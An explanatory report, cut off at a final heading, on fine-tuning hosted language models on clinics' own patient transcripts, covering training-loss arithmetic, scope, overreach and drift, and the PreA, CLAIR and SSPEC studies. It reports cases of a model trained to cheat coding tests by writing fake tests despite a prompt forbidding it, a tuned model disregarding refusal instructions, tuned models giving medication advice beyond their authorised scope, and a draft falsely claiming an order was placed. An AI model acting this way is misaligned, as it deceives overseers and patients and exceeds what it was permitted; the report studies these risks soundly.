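# Fine-tuning a general language model on an institution's own call transcripts: overreach, drift and learning from staff corrections

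## How recorded calls become a tuned model

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a chosen set of examples. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Clinics, hospitals and helplines record many of their calls with patients, and the recordings contain thousands of examples of staff replying to callers. An institution can use these examples to fine-tune a general language model, called the base model. The base model is often hosted, meaning that it runs on a provider's computers and the customer can use and tune it but does not hold its weights. The tuned model may answer callers itself or draft replies for staff, and the institution can keep training it on its clinicians' corrections. It should sound like the clinic and follow the clinic's habits, but it may also copy staff in matters that nobody meant to leave to a machine, and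 its behaviour may shift as training continues.

Machines already answer many of these calls. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reported on 3 December that the North Carolina cancer centre is extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its locations. On a triage line, nurses decide how urgent a patient's problem is. *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the share of calls going straight to triage nurses fell from 75% to 26% in the pilot. The agent, Ellipsis Health's Sage, records the reason for each call and filters out non-clinical requests, with a projected saving of 7,200 staff hours a year. Yesil cautions that sending fewer calls straight to nurses does not mean decisions are safer. A low-grade fever in a chemotherapy patient can signal a life-threatening infection, and the agent has to recognise it among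 routine calls about matters such as parking.

Amazon sells a similar service to health systems in general. Its cloud division, AWS, announced at a Las Vegas conference on 17 November 2026 that its Connect Health agents can now handle whole inbound calls. Kayser (2026) reports in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* that the agents verify who is calling, book appointments, take prescription refill requests, reset portal passwords and answer questions about things like parking, and can do several of these in one call. AWS says such routine matters make up as much as 60% of patient calls. It also says the agents give no clinical advice and transfer a call to staff when the matter is urgent or when the patient is frustrated or asks for a person.

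Neither Yesil nor Kayser mentions tuning a model on the customer's own calls. Ellipsis trained Sage on millions of real clinical conversations, according to Digital Health Insights, and ImpactAlpha's *Ellipsis Health raises $45 million for “emotionally intelligent” AI healthcare* describes the source as live patient calls over several years. But training on a vendor's general stock of calls is different from tuning a model for Duke on Duke's own recordings. The two deployments therefore show that machines now take these calls, but not that anyone tuned them on the customer's recordings.

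### From the recording to a training example

In an invented call to a cancer clinic, the caller asks to move her Thursday appointment, and the nurse finds her another slot. The caller then asks whether she should stop her blood thinner before an upcoming procedure. The nurse is authorized to advise her and can see in her chart which drug she takes, how well her kidneys work and what the procedure involves. The nurse tells her to stop the drug two days before the procedure, which is good advice.

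Before the clinic can train a model on this call, speech-recognition software has to transcribe the audio and label who is speaking in each stretch. Any mistakes carry through to the later stages. If the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the training data will contain a wrong dose. The model could also train on a patient's guess as though the nurse had said it, because the software mislabeled the speaker.

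Next the clinic removes names, telephone numbers, record numbers and anything else that identifies the patient. The best-known American standard for this, the "safe harbor" method of the HIPAA privacy rule, also requires removing dates tied to a patient. It covers voice prints too, which is one reason to train on text and leave out the audio. In the invented call, a placeholder replaces the appointment date, but "two days before" stays because it is not a date.

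Somebody then has to split the conversation into turns. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide for customers of its hosted models, describes a typical format. Each line of the training file holds one conversation, and each message in it has one of three roles. The "system" message carries standing instructions, the "user" messages are what the caller said, and the "assistant" messages are the replies the model should learn to produce, which here are the nurse's. The chart isn't in the file because the nurse read it silently.

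The format also lets the clinic give each staff reply a weight of 0 or 1. A reply weighted 0 stays in the conversation as context, but the model is not trained on it. A clinic that wants a model to reschedule appointments but not give drug advice could keep this call, leave the first reply at 1 and set the second to 0. A person (or another model) would have to go through the archive and find every such reply. The model would also have no example of what to do when a caller asks for drug advice. To provide one, the clinic would have to replace the nurse's reply with the one it wants the model to give, such as "I'll ask a nurse to call you back about that".

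The service requires at least ten training examples, and Microsoft recommends starting with 50 well-crafted ones and working up to hundreds or thousands. Microsoft also warns that a model trained on a large amount of internal data may do worse than expected unless someone first prunes the data down to the best examples. This warning applies to a call archive, which is large and unpruned.

### The training loss

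During training the model reads everything up to a staff reply and assigns a probability to each possible next word. (Strictly these are tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.) Write *x* for what came before the reply, meaning the system message, the caller's words and any earlier turns, and write *y₁, y₂, … yₙ* for the words of the reply the nurse actually gave. The loss for that reply is

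L = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

For each word of the staff reply, the loss adds the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. A word given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and a word given 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the total over all the replies, and it can only do this by making the words that staff used more probable. The formula does not account for whether a reply was medically right or whether a machine should give it.

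The blood-thinner question shows what this leads to. Suppose the archive holds 200 calls in which somebody asks it, and that staff answered in 170 of them and passed the question on to a doctor or pharmacist in the other 30. Boil the reply down to a single choice, answer or pass on, and let *p* be the probability that the model answers. The loss over the 200 calls is then

L(p) = −170 log p − 30 log(1 − p)

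The loss is lowest where its slope is zero. This happens when 170/p = 30/(1 − p), so p = 170/200 = 0.85. The model with the lowest loss therefore answers the question 85% of the time.

A model that answers these questions 85% of the time (p = 0.85) has a loss of about 84.5. The loss is about 138.6 for a model that answers half the time and about 139.9 for one that answers 99% of the time. A cautious clinic would want a model that passes on 99% of these questions, but its loss is about 783, by far the worst of the four on the measure that training minimises.

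A real training run is messier than this calculation, which assumes that nothing in the caller's words indicates which calls staff would pass on. If callers who mention a recent clot nearly always went to a doctor, the model can learn to answer them less often and other callers more often. A short training run may also stop well before the minimum, leaving some of the base model's caution in place. The 85% also depends on the deployed system drawing its replies at random in proportion to their probabilities. Many systems are set to favour the likeliest reply, which would raise the rate above 85%, and a system that always chose the likelier of the two options here would answer every time.

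Hosted providers often avoid changing all of a model's weights, and Microsoft's service uses low-rank adapters instead. A low-rank adapter leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the system adds to W, so the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. One copy of the base model can also serve many customers, each with its own small adapter. Adapters don't change the loss, so training still pulls the model towards 85%, though an adapter has less room to fit the finer detail of the calls.

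Before deployment, the clinic tests the model on validation calls, which it kept out of the training file. The provider plots the loss on the training calls next to the loss on the validation calls. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, the model is memorising its examples, and the usual remedy is to train for fewer passes through the data or in smaller steps. The provider saves a copy of the model after each pass, so the clinic can go back to an earlier one.

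Validation loss is a good check for memorising but a poor one for safety. A low loss means that the model resembles the staff on calls it has not seen, and the model that answers 85% of blood-thinner questions would also do best on that test. To find out whether the model does what the clinic wants, clinicians have to read its replies to the held-back calls and judge them against something other than the transcript.

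### Scope and the ways of failing

The system's scope is the set of things the institution has authorised it to say and do. For example, a clinic might authorise its system to move appointments, take messages for nurses, and ask anyone who mentions a blood thinner whether they have had any unusual bleeding, but not to give advice about medicines.

Overreach means saying or doing something outside scope, whether or not it is medically correct. The system is within scope when it finds the caller a new slot, but it overreaches if it then tells her to stop her blood thinner two days before the procedure. Two days may well be right for her, but the system has no authority to say so. The nurse who gave the same advice, word for word, did not overreach, because giving it is part of a nurse's job.

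At this point the clinic wanted a hand-off, in which the system passes the conversation, or one question in it, to a member of staff. The system could finish rebooking the appointment and hand off only the question about the drug. If it does so but never asks about bleeding, it has committed an omission, a failure to do something within scope. Overreach and omission can occur in the same call, and a system can avoid one by committing the other. A system that hands every caller to a nurse after the first sentence will never overreach, but it will be useless to the clinic.

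Drift is an unintended change over time in how the deployed system behaves or how well it performs. If the system hands off nine in ten blood-thinner questions in March and six in ten in September, without anyone at the clinic deciding on it, the system has drifted. If the clinic had written a protocol in June that allowed the system to answer for certain drugs, the same figures would reflect a policy. Overreach and drift are therefore hard to count at an institution that has never written down what the system may do. The transcripts can't fill that gap, because they record what staff were allowed to do.

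### Prompts and retrieval as alternatives

Instead of fine-tuning the model, a clinic could write a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation, such as to pass any question about medicines to a nurse. A system prompt takes effect at once, staff can read and change it, and the model's weights stay the same. The clinic could also use retrieval, in which the system looks up documents when someone asks a question, such as the clinic's protocol on blood thinners or the caller's chart, and gives them to the model to answer from.

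Of these methods, only retrieval could give the model what the nurse knew in the invented call. Neither fine-tuning on other people's calls nor a standing instruction can give it the name of the drug this caller takes.

Microsoft says fine-tuning gives better results than prompting alone, lets a model learn from more examples than fit into a prompt, and shortens prompts, which makes each reply cheaper and faster. HKU SPACE's *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning*, a repost of an AWS article, says prompts and retrieval help by adding context but do not give the model "native understanding" of a company's knowledge and ways of working. Microsoft and AWS both sell fine-tuning, but the claim is plausible for tone, vocabulary and routine, which a clinic would struggle to spell out in an instruction and a thousand transcripts show very well. It is much less plausible for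 a rule like "never advise on medicines", which takes one line to write and which the transcripts contradict.

The methods also interact, sometimes to the clinic's disadvantage. Microsoft advises customers to include in every training example the instructions that worked best, and to keep the same system message once the model is in use. Suppose the clinic follows this advice by putting "pass questions about medicines to a nurse" at the top of all 200 transcripts, but leaves the replies unchanged. In 170 of them, the reply now goes against the instruction. By the same arithmetic as before, the model with the lowest loss disregards the instruction in 85% of such calls. The clinic would have done better to edit those 170 replies or leave those calls out.

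Nobody appears to have published a study that tunes a hosted model on clinical telephone calls and feeds clinicians' corrections back into it. The closest study of telephone calls, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Improved Understanding of Communications With Patients* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2024), tested prompting instead. It used 430,355 sentences that call-centre counsellors at a university hospital in Seoul had written during cancer patients' calls to record what each caller first asked for. The task was only to sort these requests by purpose: treatment, records, routine questions, rescheduling or symptoms. The researchers trained two older kinds of language model on about 300,000 of the sentences, using the counsellors' categories as the right answers. They did not train GPT-4 but gave it a prompt describing the categories and, in one version, a few examples.

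The trained models beat GPT-4 on most purposes when scored against the counsellors' categories on 1,000 later sentences. An oncology nurse and two researchers then recategorised the same sentences, and they often disagreed with the counsellors. For example, the two sets of labels matched on only about 63% of the treatment sentences, mostly because of confusion with rescheduling. Against the new labels, GPT-4 with examples scored 85.2%, while the trained models scored 73.7% and 71.3%.

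One reading is that the trained models had learned how the counsellors filed calls, including their mistakes, and so scored well as long as the counsellors did the marking. The loss would lead one to expect this. The comparison is not clean, though, because Cho and colleagues also used the test sentences to refine GPT-4's prompt along with the categories. The better of the trained models still found the most symptom sentences, 93% against 88% for GPT-4 with examples and 75% without, and those calls matter most on a triage line. The records contain no staff replies, so the study does not show what a model trained on such calls would say to a patient.

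### What providers let customers tune

Hosted providers offer three main methods. Supervised fine-tuning, the method described so far, trains the model to reproduce example replies. Preference tuning uses pairs of replies to the same input, with one marked as better. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates its own replies, and training makes the ones that score highly under a rule chosen by the customer more likely. Only reinforcement fine-tuning lets a clinic write its scope into the training as a rule, by scoring a hand-off above an answer whenever a caller asks about medicines. This depends on the scoring rule detecting such questions.

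Google currently offers all three kinds of tuning for its own hosted models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised tuning became generally available for three of the smaller Gemini 3 models on 19 October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. The worked example in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. Reinforcement tuning is available for that model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, and a customer can start it from a model that has already had supervised tuning. So a clinic could train first on transcripts and then on a scoring rule for hand-offs. Using a tuned Gemini 3 model costs one and a half times as much as using the base model.

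AWS customers can tune several of Amazon's own Nova models by supervised or reinforcement methods. They can also tune some open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In February 2026, AWS extended reinforcement tuning to OpenAI's GPT-OSS and to Qwen models (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models*, 2026). A month later it opened a dozen more models to all three methods, on servers that AWS runs (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). The May 2026 version of Microsoft's guide lists supervised tuning for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families and preference tuning for most of them. It also lists reinforcement tuning for o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5.

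Most of these tunable models are smaller or older than the best ones a clinic could use with only a prompt. Google released several Gemini 4 models in the same weeks that it announced tuning for Gemini 3, and OpenAI now steers customers from GPT-5 to GPT-6.1. A clinic that tunes may therefore be comparing a weaker model trained on its calls with a stronger one that was not.

OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had not used it before, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will not be able to start new jobs either. A clinic that already has a tuned model will be able to keep using it until OpenAI retires the underlying base model, but will no longer be able to train it on corrections from its staff.

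## A hosted model tuned on local consultations: the PreA experiment in China

The closest published experiment to tuning a hosted model on a clinic's own calls took place in China. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, describe PreA, a medical chatbot they built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They fine-tuned a copy of PreA on 515 recorded consultations between local doctors and patients, and the copy did worse than the original on everything they scored. The recordings were of in-person visits rather than telephone calls, the tuned copy never talked to a real patient, and nobody trained it further on clinicians' corrections.

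### PreA and its tuned copy

Many patients in China see a hospital specialist without seeing a general practitioner first. The specialist then has no referral letter and only a few minutes with the patient. PreA, short for "pre-assessment", does part of the general practitioner's job before the visit. It asks about symptoms and medical history over eight to ten turns, by voice or text. It then lists one to three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, suggests tests, and writes a referral report for the specialist. Its scope therefore includes diagnosis and test ordering, and is much wider than that of an agent that books appointments.

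The developers shaped PreA with prompts and supporting software and did not fine-tune it. They asked 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 15 physicians and 38 nurses in 11 provinces to look for ways to make it go wrong, and revised it in response. They revised it again using simulated patients. They call the whole process co-design.

The recordings for the tuned copy came from rural clinics and urban health centres in the same provinces, 78% of them in low-income regions. Mean visit times were between 1.55 and 3.98 minutes, and the transcripts average about 390 Chinese words each. The raw transcripts had many interruptions, broken grammar, small talk and remarks that only made sense alongside a physical examination. Members of the co-design team who lived in each area corrected them by hand, and the researchers removed anything that could identify a patient. Tao and colleagues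 do not describe removing consultations in which the doctor did a poor job, though Microsoft recommends this kind of pruning to its customers.

The researchers compared the two versions using simulated patients. A language model wrote 600 patient profiles based on real cases, half of them needing more than one specialty, and five clinicians checked that every profile was plausible. The researchers used 300 of the profiles to refine PreA and kept the other 300 for the comparison. A second program played each patient and imitated difficulties that community members had described. A conversation ended when the simulated patient accepted the answer or after ten rounds without a resolution. Raters who did not know which version had written a report scored it from 1 to 5 for completeness, appropriateness and clinical relevance.

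| Mean score out of 5 | PreA without tuning | Tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Test ordering | 4.23 | 2.21 |

The tuned copy failed to give a diagnosis when one was needed in 90 of the 300 cases (30.0%), and failed to suggest a test in 118 (39.3%). It skipped questions that guidelines recommend and left out basic facts such as age and sex. It also took on an unfriendly tone, which Tao and colleagues recognised from the doctors in the recordings.

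The missing diagnoses account for only part of the drop. Even if the raters gave the lowest mark, 1, to all 90 reports without a diagnosis, an overall mean of 2.47 means that the other 210 averaged at most about 3.1, compared with PreA's 4.67. So the copy's diagnoses were also worse when it gave them, although the scores don't separate wrong diagnoses from incomplete ones.

Apart from the tone, the specific failures Tao and colleagues describe are omissions. They did not count cases of overreach, and fewer actions would be overreach for a system authorised to take histories, diagnose and suggest tests than for most others.

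### Two explanations for the drop

Tao and colleagues think the copy imitated the doctors, and a related study by an overlapping team supports them. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 110 other consultations from clinics in the same 11 provinces. Clinicians scored these at 2.86 for diagnosis and 2.68 for test ordering, also out of 5. The copy scored well above that level before tuning and slightly below it afterwards. This is roughly what one would expect, because the training loss rewards only resemblance to the doctors. The comparison is rough because the recordings were different and the clinicians were marking conversations instead of referral reports.

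The transcripts also made the doctors look worse than they were. In 39.1% of the consultations that Li and colleagues collected, the doctor examined the patient, for example by listening to the chest or taking blood pressure. A doctor who can see and examine the patient needs to ask fewer questions, and has no reason to ask the patient's sex. A model trained only on the words learns to ask the same few questions, which were enough only because the doctor could also examine the patient. This may be why the tuned model left out age and sex. Telephone transcripts should have less of this problem because a nurse who can't see the caller has to ask more aloud, although she may still read some of the answers from the chart.

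The second explanation is a general side effect of tuning on short answers. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, trained three small open models on 9,600 questions and answers, once about biomedicine and once about energy and engineering. The answers averaged about 30 tokens, compared with about 340 for the models' usual answers to general instructions. After training, the median reply on a test of instruction-following shrank from 190 words to 20, and accuracy fell by 45 percentage points on average. Scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge barely moved. In one example, the researchers asked for a letter, all in lower case, urging a friend to vote, and the tuned model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital letter.

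Something similar could have happened to PreA's copy. Doctors' turns in a three-minute visit are short, and PreA's reports have many sections. A model that no longer writes at length or keeps to a format will leave sections out, even if the doctors in its training data were thorough. The two explanations could both be true. Tao and colleagues could have tested them by tuning another copy on equally short consultations by excellent doctors, but they did not.

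The two explanations call for different remedies. If the copy was imitating poor practice, the clinic needs better examples. If short answers caused the decline, a method tested by Shi and colleagues may help. They had each model answer 9,600 general instructions before tuning, then kept it close to those answers while it learned the new material. This reduced the average decline over five general tests from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts about as well as without it. A simpler version, which trained the model on the text of its earlier answers, held the decline to 3.1 points. A clinic with a hosted model could try this version by adding the base model's own replies to the training file.

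In these tests, using adapters alone halved the decline, but the models learned only a third as much. It isn't known how well adapters would work on a larger hosted model, and they would not lead it to ask a question that the doctors in the transcripts never asked.

### When the prompt and the training conflict

PreA's prompts called for a thorough history, diagnoses, tests and a friendly manner, but the recorded consultations often did not match this. Tao and colleagues write that the tuning had "a higher behavioral priority" than the prompts, so the tuned copy followed the recordings when they conflicted with the prompts.

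This matters beyond PreA because many institutions would put their scope rules in a prompt. But Tao and colleagues offer it as an explanation and do not report a separate measurement, such as the copy's scores with and without the prompts. Their results also suggest that the override was incomplete, since the copy failed to give a needed diagnosis in only 30% of cases. Either the prompts still had some effect or the doctors in the recordings named a diagnosis fairly often, and we can't tell which without a count for the doctors.

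In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such a conflict by fine-tuning a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to accept harmful requests, which the original model always refused. The tuned model accepted every request when it had no system prompt, and 26.2% when a system prompt told it to refuse.

In another experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the same base model on coding problems, with a grading flaw that let it pass by writing its own fake test. The model learned to cheat on about half the problems. A system prompt that explicitly forbade cheating did not reduce the rate, which was 53.6%, compared with 49.8% under the prompt used in training. The difference was well within the variation between runs.

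Neither experiment involved medicine, and a large hosted model may follow its prompt more reliably than a small open one. Still, a clinic can't assume that a rule that worked before tuning will work afterwards. For example, a clinic might find in testing that the base model always follows the instruction "pass questions about medicines to a nurse". It might then tune the model on transcripts in which nurses answer such questions, wanting it to learn only their tone. If the tuned model answered a quarter of these questions despite the instruction, a line that gets 40 a week would answer about ten. The clinic would have to repeat the whole test after tuning and after each later round of training.

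It is safer to put the rule in more than one place. The clinic can edit the training replies to agree with the prompt and also have separate software look for questions about medicines and send them to a nurse before the model replies. That software will miss some questions too, but tuning the model won't change which ones it misses.

Zhao and colleagues also found a way to keep trained habits from spreading to other uses of the model. During fine-tuning, they mixed in answers that the original model had given without the training prompt. In Qwen3-4B, this cut cheating under other prompts from 69.5% to 9.2%, but cheating under the training prompt rose from 69.0% to 85.1%. A hospital could use the method to keep habits the model learned from telephone calls out of its discharge letters, for example. The method would not help keep the model within its scope on the telephone line, because the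 training prompt stays in use there.

Another approach is to strengthen the prompt's effect. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) compares the model's scores for each possible next word under the desired prompt and under the default one, then exaggerates the difference. This raised refusals on a test of off-topic requests by up to 45 percentage points, without any training. The method was overriding habits from the developer's own training, not from a customer's tuning. It also needs the full set of next-word scores, which hosted services generally do not give their customers.

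### The trial of the untuned version

After the comparison, Tao and colleagues tested the untuned version in a randomised trial at two hospitals in western China, analysing 2,069 patients. Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA on their own beforehand and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it, a reduction of 28.7%. The PreA users also found it easier to communicate with the doctor, and specialists rated PreA's referral reports as far more helpful than the usual ones. Help from staff in using the chatbot made no significant difference.

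In the commentary *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026), a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, finds the time saving the most solid of these results. But patients spent about three and a half minutes with PreA to save the doctor a little over one, so Basu sees the saving partly as work shifted onto patients. The ratings are weaker evidence because patients knew whether they had used PreA, and the "usual" report contained only age and sex, so almost any referral would be better. The trial did not measure whether diagnoses were right or whether anyone came to harm. No patient in it used the tuned copy, so it provides no evidence about the effects of tuning.

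Basu is more cautious about the tuning comparison, calling it "hypothesis-generating" and the least rigorous part of the work. On this reading, which seems right, the comparison is evidence against naive tuning on raw local recordings, but not against every use of local data. Tao and colleagues themselves ask for a comparison with better dialogue data, although their abstract presents co-design as the more effective strategy in general.

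The setup of the comparison favoured the untuned version. The raters came from the same panels that had helped develop PreA, and whenever they scored one of its reports below 3, the developers revised it. The test patients came from the same batch as those used for the revisions. The tuned copy inherited these revisions, but the tuning then moved it away from what the panel liked. The raters weren't told which version had written a report, but they could easily have guessed when the diagnosis was missing. The simulated patients also add some uncertainty, since a real patient might volunteer a symptom that the tuned copy failed to ask about, or give up on a rude chatbot. The developers also have a commercial interest in PreA, since they are discussing licensing it, according to Basu.

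Chance also affects the result, because fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees its examples. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that copies of the same model, trained on the same data with different random choices, differed in how often they complied with harmful requests, typically by 5 percentage points and in one case by 26. Tao and colleagues compared only one tuned copy. Another might have scored somewhat higher or lower, though probably not by two points out of five.

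Together, these weaknesses probably inflate the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it. Tuning on these 515 recordings very likely made PreA worse. The experiment had no version that could show whether 515 good consultations would have done the same.

### CLAIR and the effect of better examples

An older experiment at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee gives some reason to think that better examples help. In *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CLAIR to draft replies to patients' online messages to their doctors. The experiment didn't involve calls, and nobody fed corrections back into the model. The researchers tuned LLaMA-65B, an open model, on their own computers. They used 499,286 messages with their replies, from almost 3,000 staff, which was nearly a thousand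 times as many examples as Tao and colleagues had.

The first version, CLAIR-Short, was trained to follow general instructions and then trained on this archive. It learned the local style of reply. Its median reply was 200 characters long, close to the archive's 162, while ChatGPT's was about 1,600 with GPT-3.5 and 2,000 with GPT-4. Reviewers found CLAIR-Short's replies more typical of a primary care doctor and ChatGPT's robot-like.

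Four primary care doctors at Vanderbilt nevertheless preferred ChatGPT's replies when they rated replies to ten patient questions without knowing the source of each. They tended to agree that ChatGPT's were empathetic, responsive, accurate and useful as a template. They found CLAIR-Short's responsive, were neutral on empathy and accuracy, and tended to disagree that they were useful as a template. The replies that Vanderbilt's staff had actually sent got similar ratings to CLAIR-Short's, with no significant difference on any of the four measures. As with PreA, the tuned model performed at about the level of the people it learned from.

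For the second version, CLAIR-Long, the researchers added 5,000 patient questions from an online service and had GPT-3.5 rewrite the doctors' replies as longer, warmer and more informative paragraphs. The additions made up only 1% of the examples, but the median reply grew from 200 characters to 1,593. Ratings for empathy, accuracy and usefulness rose significantly and were not significantly different from ChatGPT's. CLAIR-Long remained clearly behind only on responsiveness.

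A small set of examples written to a standard can therefore change a model a great deal, even when the archive is a hundred times larger. This is encouraging for a clinic that can't rewrite thousands of transcripts. But the study used only four raters and ten questions, and the raters may have partly rewarded length. CLAIR-Long's style also came more from GPT-3.5 than from Vanderbilt, so it's unclear what the archive still contributed. Liu and colleagues attributed ChatGPT's lead partly to its stronger base model, so the study can't show how tuning would have changed ChatGPT itself. They suggested that later work focus on prompts and on connecting models to patients' records.

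CLAIR also copied particular habits, some of them good. When a patient wrote about a lingering cough, CLAIR-Short asked about shortness of breath, chest pain and dizziness, which the reviewers thought worth asking. PreA's copy had learned to ask too little, whereas CLAIR learned from doctors answering messages, who can't examine the patient and often have to write back for details. Other habits made sense only in their original setting. Some replies about prescriptions did not name the drug, because Vanderbilt's record system had probably already sent the patient the details. One reply recommended an antibiotic that was no longer the preferred choice for traveller's diarrhoea, and Liu and colleagues found that doctors in the archive had departed from the guidelines in the same way.

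CLAIR-Short drafted a reply to a patient with a suspected bladder infection that said "I have placed an order for this", meaning a urine test. The reviewers ranked this reply third out of 70, but CLAIR-Short had no way to order anything. A doctor at Vanderbilt could have written the sentence truthfully, and could still make it true by ordering the test before sending the draft. If the doctor sent the draft without ordering the test, or if the system answered patients directly, the patient would arrive at the laboratory and find no order.

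## A hospital reception model supervised by nurses: the SSPEC trial

Unlike PreA's tuned copy, a chatbot called SSPEC was used with patients. Its developers fine-tuned a hosted model on recorded conversations between nurses and patients at hospital reception desks in China. In a randomised trial, more than a thousand patients then put their questions to it, with nurses ready to step in. The conversations took place face to face, so this case still doesn't involve telephone calls. SSPEC stands for "site-specific prompt engineering chatbot", and most of the system's information about the hospital came from its prompt, not from fine-tuning.

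### From recordings to written site knowledge

For *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* (2024), Wan, Huang and colleagues collected 38,737 minutes of audio from ten reception desks, four in Wuhan and six in Shenzhen. The audio contains 35,418 conversations, averaging just over a minute each. About 43% were administrative, such as asking where to print an invoice. Another 33% were triage, which here mostly meant telling people which department to visit. Primary-care questions made up 21%, and the remaining 2% included complaints and requests to jump the queue.

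The mix varied a lot between desks. At the general desk in Shenzhen, 65% of conversations were triage and only 8% administrative, while at the surgical desk in Wuhan 31% were primary-care questions. Some of these questions called for medical advice. One patient with COVID-19 and a high fever asked which medicine to take, and another asked whether to continue taking antibiotics. The prompt that Wan and colleagues published does not exclude such questions, though many institutions would not let a machine answer them. It gives the model the role of a nurse at the first-floor desk, specifies replies that are brief but detailed enough, and includes some sample questions and answers.

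The base model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to *From general to specific* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a later account by members of the same team. The paper does not say where the model ran. OpenAI has never released its weights, so the tuned copy almost certainly ran on servers owned by OpenAI or Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models.

The team used the recordings in two ways. The main one was to distil them into written statements about the hospital. For example, four patients asked nurses about masks, cotton swabs, blood pressure monitors and a nearby medical supplies shop. From the nurses' answers, the team wrote one statement that the shop sells all three products and is on the first floor in front of the reception desk. Statements like this became the "site knowledge", which the system received in its prompt along with its role and the patient's question.

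The hospital already had a handbook with much of this information, so Wan and colleagues also tested a version of the chatbot that used it instead. That version scored 2.74 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 4.18 with the knowledge from the recordings. According to the handbook, people can walk into the examination centre in Building 7 for a check-up, but the nurses' answers included the detail that it only does check-ups on weekday mornings. The handbook also has plenty of material that no patient asks about, such as a reminder not to tear medical records.

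Distilling risks turning a nurse's remark to one patient into a general rule. One of the distilled statements is that chest X-rays are no obstacle to planning a pregnancy. That may have been reasonable reassurance for the person who asked, but someone who is already pregnant needs a more careful answer. Staff can at least find the statement and correct it.

Sun and colleagues report also using the recordings for fine-tuning, but only a random 2% of the raw dialogues, at most about 700 conversations. The team also trained the model on longer, step-by-step answers. Even the published examples of "unprocessed" dialogue are mostly polite and begin with "Hello!", unlike the nurses' replies quoted elsewhere from the recordings. When one patient asked to see an examination report, the nurse replied, "I'm not the one who reads the report!" Wan and colleagues found negative emotion in 7% of the recorded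 conversations, so a model tuned on the whole archive could have learned some of it, as PreA's copy learned its doctors' unfriendly tone.

### Removing one part at a time

To find out what each part contributed, Wan and colleagues removed the fine-tuning, the site knowledge or both, and compared the versions on an internal validation set of 7,084 conversations. They also tested plain GPT-3.5. The version without either part apparently kept the rest of the prompt, since one of its replies welcomes the patient to the hospital by name.

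| Mean score out of 5 | Factuality | Completeness | Safety | Empathy | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.18 | 3.85 | 4.13 | 4.12 | 3.75 |
| Without fine-tuning | 4.08 | 3.57 | 4.11 | 4.11 | 2.96 |
| Without site knowledge | 1.98 | 2.44 | 3.16 | 4.12 | 3.46 |
| Without either | 1.92 | 2.06 | 2.63 | 4.10 | 2.96 |
| Plain GPT-3.5 | 1.43 | 2.06 | 2.21 | 3.33 | 2.98 |

Removing the site knowledge lowered factuality by 2.20 points, and removing the fine-tuning lowered it by 0.10. This is unsurprising because no general model knows where a particular hospital takes blood. Without the site knowledge, the tuned model either gave vague answers or made things up. For example, when a patient asked whether the invoice could only be printed at the window, the model said yes, although a self-service machine also prints invoices. Factuality fell most on administrative questions, from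 4.03 to 1.43, and least on primary-care questions, from 4.28 to 2.67.

The safety score fell by almost a point too. Answers also lose marks on the safety scale for misleading people, and the largest drop was again on administrative questions, so the fall doesn't mean that the model began giving dangerous medical advice.

Fine-tuning mainly made the replies easier to follow. Readability rose by 0.79 and completeness by less. When asked where the dental department was, the tuned model gave the floor and the area in one sentence. The untuned model gave the same location twice, advised the patient to follow any signs, and added good wishes and an offer of further help. Raters gave the two replies the same marks for everything except readability. Fine-tuning did not always shorten replies. When a patient wanted to complain, the tuned model listed three ways to do so, while the untuned model gave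 only a telephone number.

Fine-tuning added 0.02 to the safety score when the model had the site knowledge, but 0.53 when it did not. Perhaps a model that has learned to answer briefly invents less when it doesn't know the answer. Fine-tuning and site knowledge had little effect on empathy. The prompt's instructions and sample answers alone raised the empathy score from 3.33 for plain GPT-3.5 to 4.10, so this clinic did not need to train a model to make it polite.

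The ablation is good evidence that fine-tuning on a few hundred transcripts will not teach a model the layout of a hospital. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general, because the model was tuned on only a small sample of the dialogues, and nobody tested what it would have learned from all of them. The factuality difference of 0.10 was not significant (P = 0.07), but it would have been with 7,084 independent scores for each version, so the tests probably used fewer scores. This hardly matters for a difference as large as 2.20.

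### Fine-tuning and retrieval for postoperative advice

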